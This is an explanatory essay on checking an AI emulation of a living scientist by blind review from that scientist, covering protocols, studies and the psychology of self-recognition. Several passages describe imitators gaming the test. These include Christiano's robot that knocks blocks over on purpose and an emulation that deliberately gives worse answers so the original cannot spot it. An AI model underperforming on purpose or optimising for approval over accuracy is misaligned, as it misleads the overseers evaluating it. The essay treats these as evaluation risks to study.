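# Testing an emulated researcher by blind review from the person it imitates

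## What an emulated researcher is, and why the original is asked to check it

An emulated researcher, or *emulation*, is an AI system that imitates the reasoning of one living scientist, called the *original*. Given a research question, it should return roughly the answer the original would have given, for roughly the same reasons. One way to check an emulation is blind review by the original, who judges each answer in a mixed set of their own and the emulation's without knowing which are which.

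In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for copying a human brain in software, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish a simulation, which reproduces only the outward results of another system, from an emulation, which also reproduces its inner causal workings. In their notation, the original system has a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it gives outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A copy with its own rule F simulates the original system if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the original's when both start from nearly the same state and receive the same inputs. It emulates the original system only if F is the same rule as f, up to a relabelling of the states.

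On that strict reading, the language models that now stand in for scientists are simulations. Blind review cannot show that one of them is anything more, because the original researcher sees only its answers, not the process that produced them. But the roadmap also allows a looser standard, which suits researchers better. Brains are noisy, and a scientist will answer the same question differently on different days. A good copy may therefore differ from its original, as long as it does something the original might have done.

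### How people build one

Builders start from a general-purpose language model and one person's papers, notes, emails, and transcripts of talks and conversations. Prompting takes the fewest resources. The builder puts some of this material into the model's input with an instruction to answer as the person would, without changing the model. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the person's texts, adjusting its parameters to fit them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a study of AI imitations of literary authors, points out that fine-tuning takes more resources than prompting.

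How a model is taught to imitate someone affects how well it does so. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), writing experts preferred people's stories to those of a model given simple instructions, but often preferred the model's stories once it had been trained on an author's books. The experts were judging only prose, though, and a model can learn someone's prose without learning their judgement. According to *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for digital copies of individuals, work on such copies has often covered only style.

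Nobody knows how much text it takes to emulate a researcher. In an unreviewed preprint, Zilberman (2025) puts the articles, emails and drafts on a dead researcher's computer at about one million words, and thinks this is enough to fine-tune a model such as GPT-4. This is only a feasibility estimate. According to Infobae's *Harvard hace clones digitales de sus profesores con inteligencia artificial* (2026), a digital double of David Shrier, a professor at Imperial College London, has answered his students since 2024 and learned from just over half a million words of his writing and teaching material.

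Some systems take an approach between prompting and fine-tuning and give the model a searchable memory of the person. *MirrorMind* (2025) describes one. The software cuts a scientist's papers, notes and transcripts into short, dated passages and indexes them by meaning and by exact wording. At intervals, a language model summarises each period of the record, with an instruction to look for shifts in the scientist's thinking. It also graphs the concepts the scientist uses and how they connect, and describes their habits of reasoning. To answer a question, the system finds the period when the scientist was interested in similar topics and uses it to refine the search for relevant passages. It then gives the model the passages, the graph and the description as its prompt.

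A person can also be emulated from their ratings or interviews instead of their texts. For *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers each rated 2,000 machine-written research ideas on a scale from −2 to 2. For each researcher, the team trained a "reward model" to predict how that person would rate a new idea, then used its predictions to train a small language model to propose ideas the person would rate highly. The resulting model has at least some of the person's taste but none of their voice. Gilbert + Tobin's *Just how human is AI becoming* describes a study that built AI agents from two-hour interviews with each of 1,052 Americans, then compared the agents' answers on standard sociological tests with those of the people themselves.

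### Why anyone wants one

Most copies of scholars so far exist for convenience or to preserve a scholar's memory. Infobae reports that seven Harvard Business School professors have replicas that rehearse investor pitches with students at any hour. Jan Rotmans, a Dutch professor with terminal cancer, is working with a studio on a version of himself that will lecture after his death, according to Yeni Şafak's *Dutch professor with cancer creates AI twin to lecture after death*.

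The motive for emulating a researcher in AI safety is that trusted judgement is scarce. Much of the field's work depends on judgements that nobody can quickly check, such as whether an argument for a system's safety has a flaw, or which of several research directions would waste a year. Few people have earned others' trust to make these judgements, and their time is limited. A faithful copy of one of them could run in many instances at once and take on the questions the person never gets to. Colleagues might also extend some of their trust in the person to the copy, though whether passing a test would justify that is a separate question.

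Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), discussed the safety of this idea on his blog. One of those posts, *Against mimicry*, which is copied on the wiki Arbital, describes a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Such a system is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand.

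Christiano objects that real systems imitate imperfectly, and an imperfect imitator can end up copying a person's failures instead of their successes. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over exactly as the person does. If its goal is to be hard to tell apart from the person, its best policy is to fail every time, because the person never succeeds slowly, even though a slow success is what the user wanted. Similarly, if the builders of an emulated researcher tune it only for resemblance, it may learn the original's easy habits and characteristic slips but not the hard part, which is being right where most people are not.

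Copying, at least in its plain form, also limits how good the copy can be. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another of Christiano's posts on Arbital, says that one well-known method for learning from an expert's demonstrations never outperforms the expert and reproduces every quirk it can measure. Christiano thinks this limit is less fixed than it looks, because the expert can use AI tools while demonstrating. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* sees difficulties in imitating people to speed up progress in philosophy. The commenter also worries that people are not safe in extreme circumstances, so imitations of them would not be either, but still thinks the idea is worth investigating.

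The company Conjecture has used similar words for a different plan. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) aims to build "predictably boundable systems", whose limits people can know in advance, and leaves fully aligned general AI for later. The FAQ entry *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* illustrates the idea with a system that plays chess well for the reasons people play chess well. Conjecture wants human-like reasoning in general, whereas an emulated researcher imitates one particular person, which has the practical advantage that the person can check the imitation.

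The automated researchers of 2026 do not imitate a particular person who could be asked to check them. The AI Scientist, the system in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), takes a project from idea to finished paper. An earlier, template-based version did so for about $10 to $15 a paper, and an automated reviewer scored the results. For *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code built the benchmark, ran it and drafted the paper, while the human author directed the work, challenged some of its conclusions and took responsibility for all of it. He had to judge whether the work was sound, not whether Claude Code had reasoned as he would have.

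*NanoResearch* (2026) comes a little closer, with a system that adapts to its user. Three PhD researchers ran it on their own projects and scored the output, and the project performance score rose from 0.65 to 0.86 over three rounds. But they were rating how well the system served them, not how well it imitated them.

Generic AI systems also seem to lack a good researcher's ability to choose concrete approaches, which a copy of that researcher would need to have. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI agents' proposals with what human research communities later published. The agents drew on much of the same literature as a community and shared its broad directions, but they seldom arrived at the concrete approaches it took.

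### Why the original should be the judge

The obvious alternative is to ask people who know the original well. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap includes such a test in its levels of success for a brain emulation, which range from an inventory of the brain's parts to continuity of personal identity. The limiting case of level 6a, "social role-fit emulation", is a personalised Turing test in which outsiders familiar with the person cannot tell whether a response came from the person or the copy. In *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, Muehlhauser (2014) used 6a as his working definition of "whole brain emulation" to set aside questions of consciousness.

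That may be the right test for a job or a friendship, but much of research stays private. A published paper shows the approach that worked. Its author also knows which approaches failed, which objection ended a promising idea before anyone else heard of it, and when a result is good enough to send out. If an emulation proposes an experiment that sounds exactly like its original, a close colleague would accept it, but the original may remember designing that experiment years ago and dropping it because of a confound that was never published.

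The little evidence on this partly supports it. Gu and colleagues tested how well each reward model predicted which of two ideas a given person had rated higher, including models that had also learned from other raters.

| Whose preferences | Model learned from that person | Model learned from the other PhD researcher | Models learned from three AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4–67.1% |
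| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8–62.0% |

AI raters are clearly poor substitutes for the person, though part of that gap may come from the different inputs those models received. The other human is a much better substitute, only two points behind in one case and five in the other. So a peer may do nearly as well as the original on general taste in ideas. But neither researcher had any history with these ideas, and the argument for asking the original depends on the person's history with the ideas being judged.

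The person a replica imitates may be the right judge of it and still not check it diligently. Harvard lets its professors inspect and correct their replicas. Jeffrey Bussgang, one of the seven, told reporters that he read his avatar's conversations at first but stopped because he trusted the team and the algorithm. Infobae reports that his colleague Shikhar Ghosh updates his replica whenever he changes his mind. This suggests another reason to ask the original, whose current views may differ from their published ones.

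### Problems that have no answer yet

Testing an emulation on problems its original has already solved is easy to arrange, but the results are hard to trust. The original's solutions are in print and the emulation has probably trained on them, so a match may be only recall. An emulation is also meant to handle questions its original has not reached. A *novel problem* is one the original has neither worked on nor written about, so there is no answer of theirs to compare with the emulation's.

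One way around this is to hide the most recent part of the record. *MirrorMind* did this for 200 scientists. Each system was given a scientist's publications up to a cutoff date and had to pick the scientist's next paper from ten summaries. On one base model, accuracy was 49% with the full memory system, 37% without it, and 10% for blind guessing. The memory system helped, but much of the accuracy evidently comes from topic alone. The method also works only for problems the scientist went on to solve, and *MirrorMind* did not consult the 200 scientists.

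The other way is to have the original answer the question afresh. Christiano proposed something close to this in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. An AI system proposes an action. Occasionally, at random or when something looks wrong, the process pauses while a human overseer, who hasn't seen the proposal, studies the situation and produces an action of their own. Another AI system, the evaluator, then sees both actions and guesses which is which. It scores 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and the proposing system scores the reverse. Christiano meant this for training, so the overseer tries to act in a way the machine can imitate. In a test, that would only make it easier for the emulation to pass, so the original should answer as they normally would. The original also replaces the AI evaluator as judge.

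### The protocol

In its simplest form the test has five steps.

1. **Choose the problems.** The organisers draft questions in the original's field, and the original strikes out any they have worked on or written about. For someone who studies the inner workings of language models, a question might be how to tell whether the reason a model gives for refusing a request is what actually made it refuse.

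2. **Collect both sets of answers.** The original writes a *reference answer* to each question without seeing the emulation's. The emulation answers the same questions at the same length.

3. **Strip identifying marks.** Names, dates and citations of one's own papers have to go, and so does anything in the formatting that points to a machine. Wording is harder. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found signs that each model keeps a characteristic style even while imitating somebody, one that differs from human authors and from other models. A neutral rewrite of every answer, the original's included, may help. Gu and colleagues used one while training their idea generators, to remove promotional wording and unwarranted certainty, and they say that whether such rewriting preserves the content needs more study.

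4. **Mix them.** Someone with no part in the judging shuffles the answers and keeps the key.

5. **Take the verdicts.** The original reads each answer and records whether they wrote it, whether they would stand by it, and whether it is right. Some weeks should have passed since step 2, since people know on sight what they wrote last Tuesday. Then the organisers open the key.

No published study appears to have run all five steps with a working researcher. The closest is an experiment in *TIGER*, where the two doctoral researchers compared pairs of ideas without knowing the source of either. In each pair, one idea came from a model that had learned that researcher's taste, and the other came from GPT-4.1, a general model. One researcher preferred the tailored idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. Choosing at random would give 19 or more about one time in ten and 17 or more nearly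 three times in ten, so the advantage may be luck. The experiment also did not include the researchers' own ideas.

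## Three questions a reviewer can answer: is it mine, do I stand by it, is it right

In the last step of the protocol, the researcher being imitated gives three verdicts on every answer. On a researcher's own papers, the three usually agree, because people mostly stand by what they wrote and think it is right. The verdicts will often differ once an emulation writes some of the answers.

*Recognition* is the verdict "I wrote this" or "I did not write this". It concerns a past event, so whoever holds the key can mark it true or false. The only difficulty is deciding what counts as writing. If the organisers reworded every answer to hide its style, the reviewer wrote none of the sentences, and "mine" has to mean that the reasoning was theirs. For an old paper with four authors, it may be unclear even whose reasoning it was.

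*Endorsement* is the verdict "I stand by this" or "I would have said this", regardless of who wrote the answer. Reviewers who stand by an answer take responsibility for it after reading it, whereas "I would have said this" is a judgment about what they would have answered without seeing it. A researcher can stand by a clever argument they would never have found, or recognize a mistake as one they would have made.

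*Correctness* is whether the work is right, whatever the imitated researcher thinks of it. This is clear enough for a proof. A research proposal isn't true or false, so the organisers have to decide beforehand what would make it right, for instance that the experiment can distinguish between two rival explanations.

The answers to these three questions can occur in any combination. The examples below concern an invented researcher who studies the inner workings of language models, and "stands by it" refers to her view today.

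| She wrote it | She stands by it | It is right | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Her experiment showing that removing one internal feature stops a model refusing requests. Three other groups have repeated it. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Her proof that a monitoring method catches every lie of a certain type. She still teaches it. One step treats two quantities as independent, and they aren't. |
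| Yes | No | Yes | An early result she withdrew when another group failed to reproduce it. The other group's code had a bug. |
| Yes | No | No | A workshop paper whose effect came from mislabelled data. She tells students not to cite it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The emulation suggests a control experiment for her current project. She adopts it, and it exposes a real confound. |
| No | Yes | No | A proof by the emulation, in her usual manner. She would sign it. It divides by a quantity that can be zero. |
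| No | No | Yes | The emulation argues that her favourite measure of honesty mostly tracks the length of the prompt. She dismisses this, and it is true. |
| No | No | No | The emulation rests its answer on a theorem that does not exist. She rejects it within a minute. |

The philosopher Daniel Dennett endorsed some answers that a language model wrote in imitation of him. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* reports that three other philosophers, Schwitzgebel, Strasser and Crosby, trained GPT-3 on his writing and put the same ten questions to him and to the model. Even experts on his work sometimes mistook his real answer for the machine's. Commenting on answers he knew were the machine's, Dennett called most of them "pretty good". He said a few were nonsense or got his views wrong, and a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado".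 He stood by those few but did not claim that he would have written them.

The original cannot report all eight rows, though. For a single claim, such as "this feature causes the refusals", it is close to nonsense for a researcher to say "I stand by that, but it is false." Philosophers call this pattern Moore's paradox. Shah and Velleman, in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005), give the example of a passenger who thinks "The plane will be safe, but I don't believe it." So on a single claim, the original's verdicts on endorsement and correctness will nearly always match, unless the original declines to judge one of them. That leaves four rows the original can report, and only somebody else, or the original later on, can report the other four.

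With a full research answer, the two judgments can differ more, since a reviewer can accept its conclusion and reject its argument. Even so, asking the imitated researcher "is it right?" after "do you stand by it?" mostly repeats the same measurement.

### What kind of claim "I would have said this" is

If the original researcher reads an answer to a novel problem and says, "Yes, I would have said that," they could be remembering, predicting their own behavior, or deciding at that moment.

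Memory is the easiest to rule out. The original has never worked on the problem, so the only earlier conclusion they could remember is the reference answer they wrote some weeks before. If they remember that answer, their judgment is "I *did* say this", which is a form of recognition.

Read as a prediction, the verdict means that if someone had asked me this question with no other answer in view, I would have given this one. People often make such claims about themselves, and many are safe. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a pupil who has learned to count in twos but continues after 1000 with 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests that he already knew, when he gave the order, that 1002 should follow 1000. Wittgenstein answers that the teacher need not have thought of that step. The teacher means roughly that if someone had asked him then, he would have replied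 "1002". Wittgenstein does not doubt this, and compares it with a man's claim that if someone had fallen into the water, he would have jumped in after him.

The teacher's claim is safe because everyone who has learned to add gives the same answer. The claim about jumping in is less certain, and a claim about how one would have answered an open research question is less certain still. It is also not obvious that the original is the best person to make that claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), Gilbert Ryle thought that self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others at most in degree, and mainly because each of us is always present to watch our own behaviour. Peter Carruthers has argued more recently that people use a single "mindreading" system to understand themselves and others. If they are right, the original has more evidence than a close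 colleague for predicting their own answers, but predicts them in much the same way.

In practice, though, an original who wonders "would I say this?" will probably judge whether the argument on the page is any good, rather than predict what they would say. The encyclopedia quotes a well-known passage by Gareth Evans about the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" Evans would answer by thinking about the state of the world, exactly as if someone had asked whether there will be a third world war, and not by looking inside himself for a belief. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because a person looks through the question about their own mind to the question about the world.

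Richard Moran built an account of self-knowledge on this observation in his book *Authority and Estrangement*. His summary, *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004), separates theoretical questions about one's own mind from deliberative ones. One answers a theoretical question, such as "What was I about to do?", by discovering a state of mind that was already there, and a deliberative question, such as "What am I going to do now?", by making up one's mind. Someone who has made up their mind by weighing the reasons can declare what they believe without examining evidence about themselves, which gives their word an authority that nobody else's description of them has.

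Shah and Velleman show why this authority does not extend to what someone believed before being asked. "Do I believe it?" can mean "did I believe it before you asked?" or "do I believe it now that I am answering?" In their comparison, a person asked whether they intend to vote can decide on the spot to vote and truthfully say yes if the question is about now, but that decision does not make "yes" true if the question is about what they intended before. García Rodríguez draws a similar distinction in *Expression and the transparency of belief*. When someone who has just thought it through says "I believe that p", they are expressing the new belief, not reporting an old one.

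So an original who reads the emulation's answer, follows the argument and says "I would have said that" is very likely in the same position as the person who has just decided to vote. They can hardly be wrong that they now agree, but they agreed after reading the answer, so their agreement is weak evidence of what they would have produced alone.

The gap can be large. Take the protocol's sample question, about checking a model's stated reason for a refusal. Suppose that the invented researcher's habits look like this:

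| Answer | Chance she gives it unprompted | Chance she accepts it on reading it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Change the request so that the stated reason no longer applies, and see whether the model still refuses | 60% | 90% |
| B. Suppress the internal activity linked to the stated reason, and see whether the refusals stop | 30% | 70% |
| C. Ask the model for its reason ten times and see whether the reason changes | 10% | 20% |
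| D. Train a model to refuse for a reason the experimenters chose, and see which methods find that reason | 0% | 100% |

A perfect copy would give A, B and C as often as she does, and she would accept 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 77% of its answers. A system that always gave D would score 100%, though she never gives D herself. If a system gives answer x with probability q(x), and she accepts x with probability a(x), her average acceptance is the sum of q(x)a(x) over all the answers. A system maximises this by always giving the answer with the highest a(x). The formula doesn't include p(x), the probability that she would give x herself, so endorsement doesn't measure how close q is to p, which is what makes a copy faithful.

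Asking the original for their first reaction may not show what they already believed. Shah and Velleman describe a similar method, in which a person puts the question to themselves as a "brute stimulus" and notices what they are inclined to say, without reasoning, because reasoning might change the belief they are trying to find. They add that one's first thought may still mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that a person can avoid drawing new conclusions only if they already know which conclusions they had drawn. On a novel problem, there may be no earlier belief to find. A research answer is mostly reasoning, so an original who isn't allowed to reason has little to report.

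The reference answer avoids this problem. The original still reasons and makes up their mind while writing it, but without the emulation's argument to lean on. The organisers have to check "I would have said this" against the reference answer before they can count it as a claim about the person and not just as agreement with a text.

Even the original has limited authority over what they now believe. Jane Heal objected to Moran that factors beyond our control largely form our minds for us. In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran (2004) accepts that most beliefs do not come from deliberation, and claims only that people can sometimes settle what they believe by weighing reasons. He calls this capacity "partial, fragile, and imperfect", and says that first-person authority holds only as far as a person's reasons determine their beliefs. They don't for Shah and Velleman's nervous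 passenger, who reasons his way to the conclusion that the plane won't crash but still believes that it will. Similarly, an original might find no fault in an argument that some AI system is safe, tick "I stand by this", and still refuse to leave the system running overnight. The refusal would then be better evidence of what they believe than the tick.

A reviewer's verdict deserves more trust than the reasons given for it. A reviewer who explains why an answer is "so like me" may be right that it is, but wrong about what makes it so. The encyclopedia describes a study by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) in which people chose among identical products and explained their preference by quality, although the chosen product's position seemed to have driven the choice. Wilson later conceded that such results apply only to unconscious influences, and that people do have privileged access to the conscious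 causes of what they do.

### When the emulation answers better than the original

Answer D is better than anything the researcher would have proposed, and she can see that. She judges that she did not write it, that she stands by it, and that it is right. The emulation failed to copy her on this question, but it proposed a good experiment.

Judging an idea is often easier than having it, so a researcher can check work somewhat beyond her own, and an emulation can surpass her by that much and still win her endorsement. If it surpasses her by more, she will tend to reject its answers. Suppose its best answer depends on a statistical method she never learned, or contradicts something she has believed for ten years. She may well mark it as not hers, not something she stands by, and wrong. An answer built on a nonexistent theorem would get the same scores, and only evidence from outside the test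 can distinguish the two.

Testing for recognition penalizes better answers more directly, because a researcher who knows her own limits can pick out the emulation's work when it is too good. If the builders train the emulation to pass as her, it will do better by giving worse answers than it could, much as Christiano's block-stacking robot does better by knocking the pile over.

An emulation can improve on the researcher in some ways and still be a faithful copy. If it reasons as she does but drops the sign errors she makes when tired, she will probably say "that's what I meant", and it seems fair to count the answer as hers in spirit. That is harder to justify when the answer uses methods she doesn't have. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgement, and the organisers should decide before they see the results.

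### The answer the original would reach after another month

An emulation may give an answer that the original researcher did not reach in the afternoon they spent on the question but would have reached with another month. A strict comparison with the researcher's reference answer counts this as a miss, which seems unfair because the emulation may have taken the researcher's own reasoning further.

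The phrase "would have said" is a problem because it doesn't specify the date or the amount of work. The original may give a different answer after an afternoon than after a month, and an emulation can match either. The organisers therefore have to fix the time allowed before anyone answers.

The original also can't confirm, just by reading the emulation's answer, that they would have reached it in a month. If they read it and agree, they will never know whether they would have got there alone. To find out, they would have to spend the month on the problem without seeing the answer and then compare, and few working researchers will do that more than once or twice.

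There may also be no single answer that the original would reach after a month. In that time they might read a paper that changes their mind, lose interest, or talk to a colleague who has already tried the idea, so their present way of thinking may not settle the conclusion. Wittgenstein made a similar point about machines. When we treat a machine as a symbol of how it moves, he wrote, its future movements seem to be there already, like objects lying in a drawer, and we forget that its parts might bend, break off or melt. So "the answer they would reach" has to mean an answer they would be likely to reach under some stated conditions, and there may be several.

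### The paper the original disowns

A researcher who has rejected one of their old papers can still agree with "I would have said this", because they remember saying it, but not with "I stand by this". An organiser who accepts either phrase as endorsement will record opposite verdicts depending on which one the researcher hears.

Moran discusses people who don't endorse one of their own attitudes, such as a phobia, but still take a kind of "external" responsibility for it by trying to manage or change it. An author can treat a disowned paper in roughly the same way, by publishing a correction and answering readers' letters, but can no longer argue for its conclusion as something they believe.

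An emulation may repeat a view the researcher has since disowned, because the old paper is probably in its training material. It would then be imitating the researcher as they were in, say, 2016. A historian might want that, but most people who want an emulated colleague want the present one. The organisers should state which year's version of the researcher they are testing for, and either leave disowned work out of the builders' material or mark it clearly. The researcher should also take care when judging whether a paragraph is theirs, because it is easy to write "not mine" next to one they find embarrassing.

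### Which question suits which purpose

If the aim is to copy a person, the test should be whether the emulation gives the answer that person would have given, checked against the reference answer. Asking the person whether an answer is theirs helps a little. If they can't tell the emulation's answers from their own, that is some evidence of a resemblance, but they may just have forgotten what they wrote. Correctness hardly matters, because a good copy makes the mistakes the person would have made.

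Someone who wants a trustworthy assistant should ask whether the original stands by the assistant's answers after reading them properly, not whether the original would have thought of them. By that test, a system that always proposes D is a better assistant than a perfect copy. The assistant's worst answers matter as much as its endorsement rate, because a single endorsed answer that is badly wrong can do more harm than twenty good ones can make up for. Strasser, who helped to run the Dennett study, told Vice that users must always be prepared for some of a machine's output to be false without knowing which.

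A proof checker, a replication or an experiment is often a better test of whether an answer is right than the imitated researcher's review, because it can catch errors the researcher can't see. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist, asked Vice's reporter how he could assess an answer to a question he couldn't answer. The imitated researcher starts in that position on a novel problem, and has to work some of it out before they can reliably judge whether the answer is correct.

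People who want an emulated safety researcher usually want the answer to all three questions to be yes. One argument for trusting the emulation is that the original researcher tends to be right and the emulation answers as they would. This requires reference answers and a good record from the original. The other argument is that the original has read the emulation's answers and stands by them. This requires only that the original reads carefully, but it covers just the answers they have read, and an emulation would soon produce far more.

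## How well people recognise their own past work

A researcher may conclude that she wrote an unsigned answer because she remembers writing it, including details such as a draft she discarded or an objection that nearly made her abandon it. She may also have no memory of writing it but infer that she did because the style and way of arguing resemble her own.

The researcher can recognise her old papers by remembering them or by inferring that she wrote them. When she judges an answer to a novel problem, she can only infer, unless she remembers the reference answer she wrote for the test. If she remembers it, she can reject the emulation's answer without considering whether she might have written it, so the organisers learn only about her memory. As she forgets her work, she relies more on inference.

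### Remembering and inferring

*Source memory* is memory of where an idea or a text came from, as opposed to memory of the thing itself. In their influential paper *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argued that memories do not include a record of their source, so people infer it from a memory's features and sometimes get it wrong. One such mistake is cryptomnesia, in which someone forgets hearing another person's idea and later takes it for a new idea of their own.

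An encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring* describes the main cues. Memories of imagined events usually contain less detail about sights, sounds, times and places than memories of perceived ones, and more about the mental work of imagining. So people tend to conclude that a memory full of perceptual detail comes from a real event. These cues are unreliable because memories from any one source vary, and the features of different sources overlap. People also use general knowledge. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, someone decides that a remembered conversation was imaginary because they do not know the other person.

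Memory of the mental work is probably the most useful cue for recognising one's own research answer. Someone who spent an afternoon on an argument may remember dead ends that the final text does not mention, and reading a colleague's argument leaves fewer such memories. But if the reader argued with the colleague's draft or tried to repair it, memories of that work become harder to tell apart from memories of their own. A researcher who has worked alongside their emulation for months would have the same trouble with its ideas.

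People also confuse sources more when the sources resemble each other. Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, had people listen to some words and imagine others, then say which they had heard. People confused the two more when they had imagined the words in the speaker's voice than when they had imagined them in their own voice or a third person's. The experiment used single words, not arguments, but the builders of an emulation are trying to produce this kind of resemblance.

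People remember what they produced themselves better than what they only read or heard. This *generation effect*, which Slamecka and Graf described in 1978, helps the original recognise their own work. Voss, Vesonder and colleagues (1987), in *Was the item recalled and if so by whom?*, found the effect when they tested people on items that either they or somebody else had recalled earlier. People were more likely to recognise an item if they had recalled it themselves, and they correctly identified who had recalled it 75–80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The advantage extends to material that people merely attach to something of their own. In four experiments by Greenwald and Banaji (1989), in *The Self as a Memory System*, people wrote sentences that each combined a noun the experimenters had chosen with the name of either their own friend or someone else's. In a surprise test,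 they recalled the nouns far better when they had paired them with their own friends' names.

Participants in the experiment by Voss and colleagues also seem to have answered "self" if they found any sign that they had recalled the item themselves, and "other" if they didn't. A researcher who follows this rule will attribute to someone else anything she has forgotten writing. She will also reject every answer the emulation wrote, however good the imitation, because she can't remember writing any of them.

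Suppose instead that when she doesn't remember writing an answer, she judges by whether it sounds like her. Some invented numbers show how much the result then depends on forgetting. Say she never falsely remembers writing something, and among the answers she doesn't remember, she claims to have written 60% of her own and 50% of the emulation's. If she remembers writing a share r of her own answers, she claims r + (1 − r) × 0.6 of them in total.

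| Share of her own answers she remembers writing | Share of her own answers she claims | Share of the emulation's answers she claims |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 50% |
| 20% | 68% | 50% |
| 0% | 60% | 50% |

The emulation is equally good in every row, but the gap between the last two columns shrinks from 42 points to 10. Only the last row shows how closely the emulation resembles her. The organisers therefore want her to have forgotten her past work, but it is hard to know how well she can still recognise it once she has.

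### Wolff's unrecognised voices and hands

The psychologist Werner Wolff studied something close to this in Berlin in the late 1920s. *Person und Form* (Keller, 2021), a history of personality testing, describes how he collected samples of people's behaviour, some without their knowledge. Participants spoke a sentence into a Parlograph, an early dictation machine. A hidden camera photographed their profile while they looked into a stereoscope. Wolff also photographed their hands as they pressed two buttons behind a curtain, in what they thought was a reaction-time test. Finally, they retold the fairy tale "Jorinde and Joringel", so that he had a written sample of the same story from each person.

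Wolff then asked participants to describe the character of the person behind each of several samples, including their own. They were much worse at identifying their own recorded voice than other people's. With every kind of sample, they judged their own material, when they didn't recognise it, with more feeling than other people's, rating it either better or worse. Keller summarises these results without figures, so it is hard to say how large the effects were.

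The failure with voices may come partly from the recording, which leaves out the sound that speakers hear through the bones of their own skull. PsyPost's *Your own voice is not just a sound* (2023) reports on experiments in which Orepić and his colleagues blended recordings of a participant's voice with another person's and asked whose voice each blend more closely resembled. Participants did better with headphones that conduct sound through bone, but only when their own voice was part of the blend.

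Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, though. People rarely see themselves walk either, but Repp and Knoblich (2004) report in *Perceiving Action Identity* that when Wolff filmed people walking in identical loose clothes with their faces disguised, they recognised themselves much better than they recognised their acquaintances. Two later teams filmed walkers as moving points of light, and only one team found that people could recognise themselves.

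The Wolff phenomenon is people's tendency to judge their own work unusually, and often favourably, when they do not recognise it. Wolff also found it with handwriting, which he showed people in a mirror. Susan Hughes and Marissa Harrison reported a similar preference for voices in 2013. People who did not know that their own voice was in a set of recordings rated it as more attractive than the others.

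Nobody has settled why this happens. Wippler-De Bruin (1972), in *Unrecognized self-judgments*, reviewed the work on the phenomenon and set out three explanations:

- **Repression and projection.** This was Wolff's own view, and he took it from psychoanalysis. The unrecognised sample brings out an unconscious judgement of oneself, which reveals the person one would like to be.
- **Self-esteem.** Huntley, who followed up Wolff's work in 1940, thought that people try to protect their self-esteem without being aware of it. The effect should be strongest when someone half recognises the sample. Someone who fully recognises it gives a more moderate judgement, for fear of seeming pretentious.
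- **Faint familiarity.** Judging a series of strangers' samples makes people slightly insecure. Their own sample feels familiar, though they don't know why, and this small relief produces a favourable judgement.

Wippler-De Bruin found Wolff's explanation the least satisfactory, since repression is supposed to deal with painful feelings and these judgements were mostly pleasant. Her own experiments did not settle the question. She had expected extraverts and introverts to differ in how favourably they judged distorted samples of their own handwriting, but found no clear linear relationship. She did confirm that the phenomenon does not depend on earlier experimenters' techniques. She also pointed out that if faint recognition causes it, it makes little sense for psychologists to keep calling the samples "unrecognised".

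This matters for blind review because a reviewer who ticks "not mine" may still have partly recognised the work in a way that affects their other verdicts. If the familiarity explanation is right, an emulation good enough to feel familiar would get the same favourable treatment as the reviewer's own work, whether or not its answers deserved it. However, these experiments dealt with judgements of character, and a researcher checking a proof can rely on more than a feeling.

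People may also have a motive for not recognising themselves. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim considered whether misidentifying voices could be self-deception, which they defined as holding two contradictory beliefs at once and having a motive to stay unaware of one of them. A researcher embarrassed by an old paragraph could have such a motive.

People rely partly on what they hear to know what they have said, even while they are speaking. PsyPost's *People rely on what they hear to know what they're saying* describes an experiment in which Lind and colleagues replaced words in what people heard themselves saying. When people did not notice the swap, they accepted the substitute as their own word about 85% of the time, even though it conflicted with the movements of their tongue and jaw and their memory of the right answer. If people can make this mistake about a word they have just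 said, the original researcher's sincere "I wrote this" about a paragraph from last year is not strong evidence that they wrote it.

### Pianists who know their own playing

The best evidence that people can recognise their work without remembering it comes from music. Repp and Knoblich recorded 12 trained pianists, all Yale students, playing 12 short and mostly unfamiliar classical excerpts. The keyboard was silent for half of the excerpts, so the pianists could not hear themselves play. Repp and Knoblich also corrected obvious wrong notes so that nobody could recognise a performance by its mistakes.

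About two months later, each pianist heard all 12 performances of each excerpt, knowing that one was theirs, and answered the question "Is that me playing?" on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes". They rated their own performances much higher than the average for the other pianists. The gap between their own ratings and those of the other pianist they rated highest was much smaller, though still statistically significant. They quite often gave their own playing a low rating and somebody else's a high one. A few rejected nearly everything, including their own performances, much like the people who answer "other" whenever they don't recognise themselves.

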